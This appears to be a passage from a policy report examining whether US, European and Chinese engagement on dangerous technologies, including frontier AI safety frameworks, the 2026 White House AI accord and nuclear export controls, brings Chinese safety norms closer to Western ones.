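# Does engagement with China bring its technology safety norms closer to Western ones?

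## What the question asks and how an answer could be tested

American and European governments, scientists and companies have talked with Chinese counterparts about dangerous technologies for decades. The talks have covered nuclear weapons and reactors, cyberspace, carbon emissions and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. One hope is that Chinese safety practice will become more like Western practice.

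Observers disagree about whether engagement brings China's technology safety norms closer to Western ones. On the assimilation view, sustained contact gradually brings Chinese practice into line with Western practice. On the non-comparability view, the political systems differ so much that similar words or documents do not mean similar practice, however long the contact lasts. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls another possibility "safety in parallel", in which each country reduces AI risk out of self-interest, with limited exchange and no need for a binding agreement.

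The dispute mixes up how far Chinese practice changed with whether engagement caused the change. These questions are easier to answer separately. Convergence means that two countries' norms or practices become more alike, whatever the cause. Two cities that both start chlorinating their water after cholera outbreaks have converged, even if their engineers never communicated.

Engagement is sustained contact meant to influence or inform the other side, through official talks, joint research, technical exchange or shared institutions. Diplomats distinguish Track 1, talks between governments, from Track 2, talks between non-officials such as scientists and former officials. The incident channel, which the US and Chinese governments agreed to in September 2026 for reporting serious AI incidents, is part of Track 1. A Chinese engineer who downloads an American company's safety policy and copies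 a page of it has taken part in neither track. Such cases are common in AI because the companies publish so much.

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should build, test, disclose or restrain a risky technology. It may be written into a statute or exist only as something competent firms expect of one another.

### Western AI safety norms in late 2026

Most of the Western norms at issue concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The central document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy,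 in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

The core of such a framework is an if-then promise. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer must put stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic met one such promise in May 2025, when it activated a tier of protection that uses classifiers to screen what users type and what the model answers.

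The "if" in these promises depends on dangerous-capability tests, which are less decisive than the promises themselves. Anthropic (2026) concedes that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. Two firms with the same written threshold could easily disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

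Outside audits are at an earlier stage. Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to verify developers' safety claims using deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out serious deception. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice on the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to government testing, which lets the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

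Legislators have turned part of this into law. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act as measures that require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. The legal version is not always stronger. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as weaker than the voluntary policy, with nothing binding on models the company uses internally. The state laws also may not last, because a proposal summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) would override state AI laws, though it had not been enacted when AGORA collected it in July.

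Anthropic's safety framework is the best example of how fast such frameworks change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which held that the company's safety levels "implicitly [require] us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that pledge, arguing mainly that a developer who pauses alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. It kept its existing protections, recast several more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry, and added public Risk Reports every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals.

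How much this changed depends on how firm the pledge was to begin with. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was pulling ahead without equivalent ones, and they had already thought an actual pause unlikely. Losing the pledge still troubled them at first, and they also worried that other firms, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July. By March 2026, a Chinese company that had faithfully copied the 2023 text would have had a stricter written pledge than Anthropic.

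The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, pulled in the other direction, towards more oversight, but only by consent. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI undertook to:

- run internal controls on dangerous capabilities, and on models that break into computer systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking those controls;
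- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- put a committee of the board in charge of the whole arrangement.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text names no common auditor or single testing method. In early December, the signatories accepted deadlines of 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

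Anthropic had changed its practices again by November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that month, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. He also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, compared that wait with the 60 to 90 days he recommends in the same essay. Because Western practices change too, anyone claiming that China has moved closer to them needs to name a specific practice and a date.

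### The Chinese side, and the word anquan

China is a party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the government and sets the priorities that ministries work within. Several bodies handle AI. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, the Cyberspace Administration of China began as a regulator of internet content and became the dominant technology regulator after 2020. TC260, a standards committee associated with it, turns broad rules into technical requirements that companies can follow. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the industry itself. The state's planning commission gained influence after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the leadership wanted growth and was willing to give up some control to get it.

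The main Chinese AI developers include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, whose R1 model put Chinese AI at the global frontier in early 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba are known for open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify because the trained parameters are public. Developers cannot recall these models, so safety measures that depend on controlling access after release have little effect on them.

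Translation is another problem. The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety", as in the safety of a bridge, and "security", as in the security of a bank. In official use it also includes political security, which means protecting the Party's rule. A translator who picks one English word can make a Chinese text seem to agree with Western norms when it doesn't, or hide real agreement.

A pledge that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 uses the word anquan in its Chinese title, and its English version uses the phrase "AI safety and security". China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, compared the pledge with a standard that the Cyberspace Administration released three months later. Both documents call for red-teaming, in which testers put difficult questions to a model to find where it fails. But the standard's list of 31 main anquan risks opens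 with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. China Media Project concludes that Western observers who saw a shared idea of safety in the pledge had found an "imagined convergence".

That reading is right about the history but may understate what came later. The Carnegie Endowment agrees that "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control before late 2022. It also finds that a growing number of senior academics and experts close to the government have since argued for work on catastrophic risks, such as humans losing control of AI. The term "AI safety" alone doesn't show which of these a document is about, so it is more useful to look at what the document tells developers to test for.

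### Five steps from words to checkable practice

A single measure of how far a norm has been adopted makes it easier to compare cases as different as reactor exports and chatbots. The five-step scale below illustrates each step with the same invented norm, that AI models should not help anyone make a biological weapon.

| Step | Example |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Official words | A minister tells a conference that AI must never help anyone make a pathogen. |
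| 2. Signed commitment | Ten developers sign a pledge to test their models for this. |
| 3. Domestic rule | A regulator bars the release of any model that has not gone through the tests. |
| 4. Actual practice | A developer runs the tests, finds a problem and holds the model back until engineers have fixed it. |
| 5. Practice that outsiders can check | An independent laboratory gets access to the model, repeats the tests and publishes the results. |

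A norm can reach these steps out of order. A firm may run tests for years without promising to, and a state may write a rule that nobody enforces. A high step does not make a norm good or Western, since a censorship requirement can also reach step four.

The West's own record on this scale is uneven. The White House accord is at step two, SB 53 is at step three, and Anthropic's classifiers are at step four. Few examples reach step five. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in October 2026 to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices and published findings a month later, but such arrangements are new. A Chinese developer that stops at step four is therefore not obviously behind most of its American competitors.

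### Four tests of cause

Suppose a Chinese norm has climbed two steps. Four tests help to decide whether engagement had anything to do with it.

The easiest test to apply is whether the change came after the contact. If it came before, engagement did not start it, but a later change is only weak evidence that engagement was the cause. For example, Anthropic says its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. That is plausible, but the timing would be the same if all three companies had been responding to the same political pressure.

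A traceable channel of influence is better evidence. The channel could be a person who attended the talks and later drafted the rule, or a distinctive phrase or procedure that appears on both sides. Outsiders seldom see drafts of Chinese rules, so failing to find a channel is weak evidence that there was no influence.

The test of domestic interest is the hardest, because it requires judging whether China would have made the change without engagement. Researchers can look at whether officials were already working on the problem, what they stood to gain at home, and whether similar firms or ministries without foreign contact made the same change.

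The last test is survival, meaning whether the change outlasted the contact. If a practice collapses when the meetings end, the meetings were probably sustaining it. If it continues, the result is harder to interpret, because engagement may have created a lasting habit or the practice may never have needed engagement. Survival is better evidence of how deep a change went than of who started it, and it has to be read together with the other tests.

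An invented case shows how they work together. An AI developer in Hangzhou sends two engineers to a safety workshop in Singapore in March and publishes a risk framework in September. The organisers tell their funders that the workshop worked.

So far the organisers' only evidence of influence is timing, and the company has reached step two on the five-step scale. If an internal plan for the framework dates from January, even the timing would be weak evidence. If the two engineers wrote the document, and it contains an unusual, previously unpublished testing procedure that the workshop taught, the organisers would have identified a real channel of influence. A paragraph copied from Anthropic's website would show some Western influence, but it would not show that the Singapore workshop was necessary.

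The investigator then looks at the company's competitors. Suppose a Chinese regulator had announced in May that it would expect such documents, and five rivals that sent nobody to the Singapore workshop also published frameworks by the autumn. In that case, the workshop probably did not lead the company to publish its own. If only the firms that attended published frameworks, the organisers have a stronger case, but the evidence is still limited because companies that send engineers to safety workshops may already have cared about safety.

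The following year the government stops the engineers from travelling. The company still tests its next model using the procedure from Singapore, and delays the release when the model fails. The norm has now reached step four and persisted after contact ended. Given the regulator's announcement, the most likely explanation is that domestic pressure led the company to write a framework and the workshop made its tests good enough to catch the fault.

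## Why engagement might or might not change China's norms

The hypothetical developer in Hangzhou published a framework because of a Chinese regulator, and a foreign workshop improved its tests. Specialists on China disagree about whether domestic or foreign influence usually matters more. Some doubt that such a document would mean much in China, whoever inspired it.

### Assimilation: how contact could change practice

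American officials in the 1990s spoke of "constructive engagement" with China, but it was never very clear how meetings would change China's behavior. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, tried to work out how in *Social States* (2007), a study of Chinese diplomats who took part in arms control and regional security bodies between 1980 and 2000. He asked why China accepted limits on itself that did nothing for its material power, and he described three processes by which a newcomer picks up a group's habits.

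Mimicking is the simplest mechanism. A newcomer who doesn't know the rules copies everyone else because that is safe. Copying can have lasting effects even if nobody believes in the norm yet. A ministry that joins a technical negotiation needs people who can write technical papers, and their careers then depend on the negotiation continuing. Ambrosetti (2010), in a review of *Social States*, finds this part of the book's argument convincing for arms control experts in China's foreign ministry.

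Under social influence, an official goes along with the group to gain status or avoid embarrassment, but may privately think the rule is pointless. Persuasion changes what the official believes about cause and effect, or about what is right.

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese AI company thinks that no chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen. Test results from a foreign laboratory persuade her otherwise, and she starts testing for the risk. She will probably continue even if the foreign contact ends. Her colleague runs the same tests so that he doesn't look careless at conferences, and he may stop if he is no longer invited. While the contact lasts, nobody could tell their motives apart by watching them work. In another review, Foot notes that Johnston wants scholars to count both kinds of behaviour, since people can move towards a group's norms without changing their beliefs.

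Foot also stresses that the book is about individuals and groups within institutions, and does not treat the state as a single person who learns. Persuading a dozen Chinese experts is therefore not enough to persuade China as a whole, because they still have to win arguments at home against people who never went to the meetings and who may be worse off under the new norm.

Johnston did not write about AI developers, but it is fairly easy to see how his processes could apply to them:

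- **Shared research** is the likeliest route to persuasion, since researchers who build a test together have to agree on what would count as a dangerous result.
- **Technical standards** encourage mimicking. An engineer who sits on an international committee can bring its templates home and use them before her company has views of its own.
- **Reputation** is a matter of social influence. A laboratory that wants leading scientists to take it seriously may start publishing safety results because they do.
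- **Foreign customers** could change practice fastest of all, for example if a German bank refused to buy a model without a test report.

The German bank doesn't fit the theory, though, because Johnston set out to explain cooperation without material rewards, and a company that runs tests to win a contract is responding to money. Ambrosetti doubts that reputation can be separated from material interest even for diplomats, because a state's standing affects the resources its leaders can command. The two are even harder to separate for a company, which can turn a good reputation into sales. If a Chinese developer with many foreign customers adopts Western safety tests, outsiders will struggle to tell whether its engineers came to accept the norm or its sales team asked for a certificate.

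The evidence behind the theory also has limits. Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews, but Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that the interviews were anonymous and date from 1996 to 2001, and that secrecy around Chinese security policy made the research difficult. Ambrosetti finds persuasion the least convincing of the three processes, partly because the case for it relies on official speeches and media coverage. He thinks Johnston never rules out the possibility that Chinese leaders joined regional bodies simply to resist American pressure. Disapproval also failed in some cases, neither bringing China into the treaty banning landmines nor changing its position on human rights.

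Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment comes close to the assimilation view on AI. His *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) describes a "surprising convergence" in how China and the West understood frontier AI risks after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, to which Britain had invited China. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to stop humans losing control of AI, and a major Communist Party plan had called for a body to oversee AI safety.

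These are official words, the first step on the scale. Singer praises the decision to invite China but attributes the convergence to developments inside both countries, so it is unclear how much the summit contributed. He also sees no convergence in part of Chinese practice, because China's rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

### The quarrel over whether engagement failed

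The debate about safety norms is part of a much larger one about American policy toward China. In "The China Reckoning" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2018), Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner argued that decades of diplomacy and trade had brought neither the political nor the economic openness that American policymakers had expected. Both later held senior posts on China policy in the Biden administration, and by then the view that engagement had failed was common in both parties.

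Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*, replied that critics were judging engagement by an aim it seldom had. He cited officials from the period. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, said progress on human rights would be "gradual, at best, and is by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, told business leaders in 2000 that bringing China into the World Trade Organization was not in itself a human rights policy. Chas Freeman, a diplomat who had worked on China since the Nixon years, recalled that American policy was almost entirely about China's behaviour abroad.

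One of Johnston's own quotations seems to weaken his case. In early 1997 President Clinton said that economic change and outside information would increase "the spirit of liberty" in China, compared this with the fall of the Berlin Wall, and added, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston takes him to mean that Chinese society would put pressure on the government, not that democracy would follow. That reading is possible but generous. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018), which is critical of the old policy, lists a more liberal China as one of the two most important assumptions behind it. Both accounts could be right, because officials can hope for something without making it the goal of a policy.

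Johnston's other main argument bears more directly on safety norms. He argues that there are many international orders, covering subjects such as trade, arms control and political rights, rather than one Western-led order that China either accepts or rejects. China supports some of these orders much more than others. In 1997 Clinton named six areas in which engagement should draw China in: security partnerships, open trade, arms control, coalitions against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston judges that China had become more supportive of existing norms in every area except human rights.

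He says only that engagement "has been associated with" greater support. This is mostly evidence about timing rather than cause, since China had its own reasons to want export markets and cleaner air. MacroPolo (2019), drawing on public sources from the Clinton years, likewise concludes that engagement had successes but did not make Beijing a full partner.

Johnston also asks critics to say what would have happened without engagement. They tend to imagine that the United States would have started competing with China 20 years earlier and been safer for it. He thinks it at least as plausible that the United States would have faced an isolated, heavily armed China with no stake in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody can check either scenario, and Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) makes the comparison harder still by arguing that China's course depended on accidents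 of domestic politics. If Li Keqiang had beaten Xi Jinping in the 2007 leadership contest, the same American policy might now look much better.

The failure to liberalise China does not show that safety talks fail too, because a country can maintain its reactors well without holding elections. That failure is relevant to safety only if safe practice, or proof of it, depends on institutions that China lacks.

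### Non-comparability: five claims about the political system

Aaron Friedberg of Princeton argues in a book that engagement with China failed because Washington underestimated the Communist Party's resilience and ruthlessness. *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a review of the book in The National Interest, replies that engagement "just hasn't succeeded yet", but without a deadline for success, no evidence could count against that claim.

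The non-comparability view is really several claims, and each of them would stop a norm at a different point on the five-step scale.

If the Party stands above the law, the first problem arises at step three, the domestic rule. A Chinese regulator can bar the release of dangerous models, and the rule may bind an ordinary start-up. But if Party leaders want a model built anyway, perhaps for the military, no judge can stop them. The rule would look like a Western statute but would not bind the state, the most powerful developer in the country.

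China's lack of independent courts and newspapers threatens step four, actual practice. In the United States, an employee who knows that her company skipped its safety tests can talk to a reporter, and an injured customer can sue. China has to rely much more on its regulators to notice such failures. They may be very good at this when they care about the subject. A censor has strong reason to catch a chatbot that mocks the Party, but may not look as hard for one that gives useful advice about making viruses.

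Secrecy blocks step five, which is practice that outsiders can check. It is less of an obstacle for open-weight models, because foreign laboratories can download and test them without permission. But they can't learn from the download how the developer tested the model before release, or which models it has kept for its own use.

The claim that firms cannot refuse the state affects steps two and four. A company's pledge to hold back a dangerous model offers little assurance if a ministry can order its release. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, recall that Google entered China in 2006 with a censored search engine and left in 2010 after concluding that it could not operate there without giving the Party control over its results. Google could refuse because it could operate elsewhere, an option few Chinese companies have. But the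 state can also order companies to test their models, while the American signatories of the White House accord face no such compulsion.

Finally, if "safety" includes political control, the confusion begins at step one and continues up the scale. Wong and Fedasiuk, fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, say that China has treated model safety primarily as a matter of regime security. They cite a government-linked institute's AI safety benchmark, which has a category for "sensitive politics" that includes territorial claims and historical issues. Under one technical standard, developers should sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject that body if more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and negative" information. A developer could follow that standard perfectly, and so reach step four, without testing for any of the dangers that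 worry Western researchers. China Media Project made a similar argument about the wording of the Chinese companies' 2024 pledge. Wong and Fedasiuk accept, however, that some aims are shared, such as keeping AI away from bioterrorists and cybercriminals.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a Cold War case that counts against the strongest version of the view. The United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which help prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches. Like China, the Soviet Union was a secretive one-party state without free courts or newspapers. Its leaders still had good reason to want control of their own warheads, and the links work the same way under any political system. Political differences may make it harder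 for outsiders to verify a safety practice more than they keep a country from adopting it.

### Norms may also travel from China outwards

The arguments above assume that influence runs from the West to China. Olson complains that *Social States* ignores how the other participants changed after years of dealing with Chinese diplomats. Wong and Fedasiuk think influence in the other direction is now the larger concern, because China uses AI diplomacy to spread its own rules and win markets for its companies.

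They describe three routes. First, China is active in the international bodies that set technical standards and, by its own count, submitted 505 proposals to the two main ones in 2025. Second, it builds regional arrangements, including an AI safety network with Southeast Asian countries. They consider the third route, infrastructure, the most important. Chinese firms have invested or contracted more than $22 billion in digital projects across 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that already has Huawei equipment in its data centre and works with a Chinese consultant may find it convenient to adopt Chinese rules too.

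American companies would then face the choice Google faced, but in many more countries. They could build a special version of a model for each one, stay out, or suppress answers that Beijing dislikes, while Chinese models would already comply.

Wong and Fedasiuk show more clearly that China is trying than that it is succeeding. A count of proposals doesn't measure how many were adopted, and they acknowledge a debate over whether China is simply maximising volume. They mention joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, but most of their case concerns what might happen. Their argument is still a useful warning for anyone measuring convergence. Chinese and foreign negotiators may sign the same text because the foreigners changed their position, and Chinese officials may attend safety meetings to teach others China's norms.

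### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026) agrees with the sceptics about trust and binding treaties but still wants the two governments to talk. He wrote *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* in July, after the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing produced an agreement to hold official talks on AI. He expects the most important decisions to come from within each country, for reasons of national and political self-interest. Neither government needs the other's example to see why it shouldn't lose control of a powerful model.

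On this account, engagement has two modest benefits. It can make each side better at building safe systems, which matters because an AI catastrophe could cross borders. It can also let each side know what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none, and may race harder as a result.

Sheehan thinks methods for testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control would be among the most valuable things to exchange. He admits that this is delicate, since knowing how to test for an ability can come close to knowing how to build it. But if a technique would make a model, for example, 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he argues that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

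These numbers are invented, and nobody has a unit of safety with which to calculate real ones. They illustrate why a small gain for a rival's technology can be worth accepting in return for a large fall in shared risk. The hard cases will be techniques where experts disagree about both the size of the gain and the fall in risk. Small gains in capability could also add up over dozens of exchanges.

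Sheehan argues that trust is "both unrealistic and unnecessary". If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans shouldn't simply believe them. But after a few hours of detailed questions, it often becomes obvious whether the other side has thought about the problem. An official who can explain why a particular test gives false alarms has probably worked with people who ran it. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, as distinct from its intentions. That falls well short of step five, because a government can fully understand a risk and still choose to take it.

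Sheehan would also walk away from talks in which China offered to do more on safety if the United States relaxed its controls on exports of advanced AI chips. Making AI safe takes years of work on a problem that keeps changing, and he doesn't think anyone does that well as a grudging favour to a foreign government. Motives matter less on the assimilation view, since a habit that begins as a concession might stick.

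Sheehan does expect ideas to pass between China and the United States. He says that China's AI policy community has "no issue" with adapting good American ideas, and he wants Americans to study how China registers and tests models, while rejecting the censorship. This kind of borrowing differs from assimilation because the borrower had already decided to solve the problem. The two are easy to confuse because borrowing can also make the countries' practices look more alike.

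### Which exchanges could spread capability

RAND's commentary, published 18 months before Sheehan's essay, is more cautious about technical talks. It warns that many safety techniques can also make a model more capable, or more useful to an authoritarian government. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and those raters can reward honesty or loyalty to the Communist Party.

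Other techniques can be repurposed. A developer could use the exercises in a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to train a model to carry them out. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, aims at safety but has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips.

Even technology that only improves safety can increase risk. RAND compares it to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. One reason American officials didn't share permissive action links with Pakistan was the worry that, with better control over its warheads, Pakistan might keep them closer to launch. Similarly, a Chinese general might put a slightly more reliable AI system in charge of something that no AI system should yet control.

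RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss non-technical subjects, such as:

- how companies manage risk;
- which abilities should count as "red lines" that call for extra concern;
- how to report incidents;
- how to run a government safety institute.

China may have more to teach than the United States about reporting AI incidents. In January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to do it.

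RAND partly accepts the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will find most of these techniques anyway, but thinks a lead of a few months could still matter if progress speeds up. RAND's argument is strongest for unpublished work, because Chinese engineers can already learn the techniques that American companies have published, whether or not the two governments meet.

Sheehan's and RAND's positions are closer than they first appear. Sheehan would fall back on broader discussions of testing if technical exchanges proved too risky, and RAND wants early contact between experts so that deeper cooperation is possible later. They differ on where to begin, which affects what engagement could achieve. Discussing incident reporting might improve a Chinese rule (step three), but it would do much less to help an engineer in Hangzhou find out whether her model is dangerous (step four).

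### What each position predicts

None of these writers sets out predictions for every case that follows, so the ones below are inferences from their arguments.

| Case | Assimilation | Non-comparability | Safety in parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear safety and export controls | Chinese experts who join foreign bodies press for stricter rules at home. | The rules look Western, but the state ignores them when it wants a deal. | China tightens the rules where accidents or the spread of weapons would hurt it. |
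| Military hotlines | Officers use them more as contact grows. | Officers wait for political permission, so calls go unanswered in a crisis. | Both sides use them when both fear an accidental war. |
| Commercial cyber-espionage | Hacking falls and stays low. | Hacking continues where outsiders cannot see it. | Hacking falls for as long as restraint pays. |
| Climate and air pollution | Chinese policy follows the foreign talks. | Outsiders cannot rely on the reported figures. | Domestic worries drive policy, and foreign expertise makes it work better. |
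| Government talks on AI | Shared wording leads to new Chinese rules. | The talks produce words that each side reads differently. | The talks produce few binding promises but some useful knowledge. |
| Company pledges | The firms with most foreign contact go furthest. | Firms sign, then do what the state wants. | Firms test for dangers that could hurt them, often with borrowed methods. |
| State rules for AI | Rules cover catastrophic risks after contact with foreign experts. | Political content stays at the centre. | Rules cover a danger once officials fear it at home. |
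| Independent tests of models | Chinese models become more like Western ones as contact continues. | Models are strict about politics and lax about other dangers. | Results vary with how much each danger worries China. |

Several of these predictions overlap. If Chinese factories become cleaner after ten years of foreign advice, both the assimilation view and safety in parallel can explain the result. The most informative cases are those with either contact or self-interest, but not both. Where China has had long contact but little to gain, assimilation predicts a change and safety in parallel predicts very little change. Safety in parallel also predicts that China will act without any contact if it has much to gain, though perhaps clumsily.

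The non-comparability view is easiest to test at the top of the scale. A single Chinese practice that outsiders have properly checked would show that secrecy is not an absolute barrier, but would not affect the claim about political control. That claim would be weakened if Chinese regulators punished a company for ignoring a non-political danger. Wong and Fedasiuk's argument also calls for checking whether Western or third countries have moved towards China's rules, since that can make two sets of rules more alike too.

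## Nuclear safety, non-proliferation and export controls

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and for two decades stayed outside most of the agreements meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Mao Zedong regarded Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's plan to share civilian nuclear technology under strict rules, as imperialist propaganda. By 2004 China belonged to most of the bodies it had once rejected. American scientists and diplomats had been in contact with their Chinese counterparts for much of that time, so the case includes a lot of both engagement and change.

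### Two decades of joining

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in 1984, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997 and has visited China about 40 times. China became a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. It had "lambasted" both treaties for years, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules on nuclear exports in 1997. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment.

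The treaties are signed commitments, step two on the five-step scale, and the export rules are step three. China had to give up more for some of these than for others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets China and the four other recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and it discourages China's neighbours from getting their own, so a government that cared only about its own security could easily have signed it.

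China gave up more by signing the test ban. It had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, against 1,054 by the United States, and Hecker thinks it can't now field warheads much more sophisticated than the designs it tested in the 1990s. Johnston, who makes the treaty one of his main cases in *Social States*, argues that China signed largely for the sake of its image, because blocking a treaty that most of the world wanted would have damaged its standing.

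In March 1994, a senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that China would certainly sign the test ban treaty, but only after a few more tests. China continued testing until July 1996, although the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped. Concern for its image may explain why China accepted a deadline, but its weapons programme used the tests before then to develop smaller, lighter and safer warheads.

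China has not conducted a full-size nuclear test for 30 years. The United States has recently claimed that China has conducted very small tests, but this is still unconfirmed. Foreign monitoring stations can detect a large underground explosion without China's permission, so outsiders can check that full-size tests have ended (step five), even in the most secretive part of the Chinese state. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test-ban treaty.

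### Pressure, rewards and a new body of experts

Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant restraint* is the standard history of these changes. It covers 1980 to 2004, with separate chapters on nuclear exports, missiles, American missile defence and the growth of a Chinese arms control community. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book, its main finding is that American diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role". On this account, diplomacy helped Chinese leaders to recognise the dangers of proliferation and then to change what China did.

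That claim about cause favours engagement, but diplomacy includes threats and rewards as well as explanation. In 1985 the United States and China signed an agreement that would let American companies sell China nuclear reactors, but Congress held it up over China's exports to other countries. China issued its 1997 export rules shortly before President Jiang Zemin visited Washington that October. Around the visit, it also promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. President Clinton then cleared the way for the agreement to take effect. The timing suggests that China acted more to secure the agreement than because its views had changed.

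The growing influence of specialists inside China may explain what happened after the bargain. Gill and Medeiros connect this influence with the new policies, and Johnston traced a similar growth of expertise among the diplomats China sent to disarmament talks in Geneva.

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is a first-hand account by an American engineer at Sandia, another of the nuclear weapons laboratories. It describes a workshop in Beijing in August 1997 on how American weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports by advising on what belongs on the control lists, reviewing licence applications and training customs officers. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to attend. One representative of their academy concluded that it should have the same role in China, saying that "the government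 has to listen to us."

The State Council issued its nuclear export rules the same week as the workshop, so the workshop can't have caused them, although American officials had already been discussing export controls with China. The workshop could still help China apply the rules. The Chinese participants wanted to know how control lists were drawn up, and Prindle found that they did not fully understand what members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to do. China joined the group seven years later. The workshop could plausibly have influenced that decision, but nobody has shown that its participants pressed for membership.

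Three Chinese nuclear institutes competed during 1997 for the leading technical roles in arms control, and expertise learned from Americans presumably helped them compete. A scientist could sincerely come to believe in export controls and also notice that they made his institute more important. Pressure and rewards seem to explain the timing of China's promises better than persuasion does, though persuasion more plausibly explains why China had people able to carry out some of them.

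### Missiles for Pakistan

China's record on missiles is much worse. In 1987 the G7 governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. China did not help write its guidelines and has never been a member.

In 1991 the United States sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a short-range missile. It lifted the sanctions the next year, after China promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime guidelines. The United States imposed new sanctions in 1993 over further transfers and lifted them in 1994 after another Chinese promise. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country build missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. Less than a year later the United States sanctioned another Chinese company over transfers to Pakistan.

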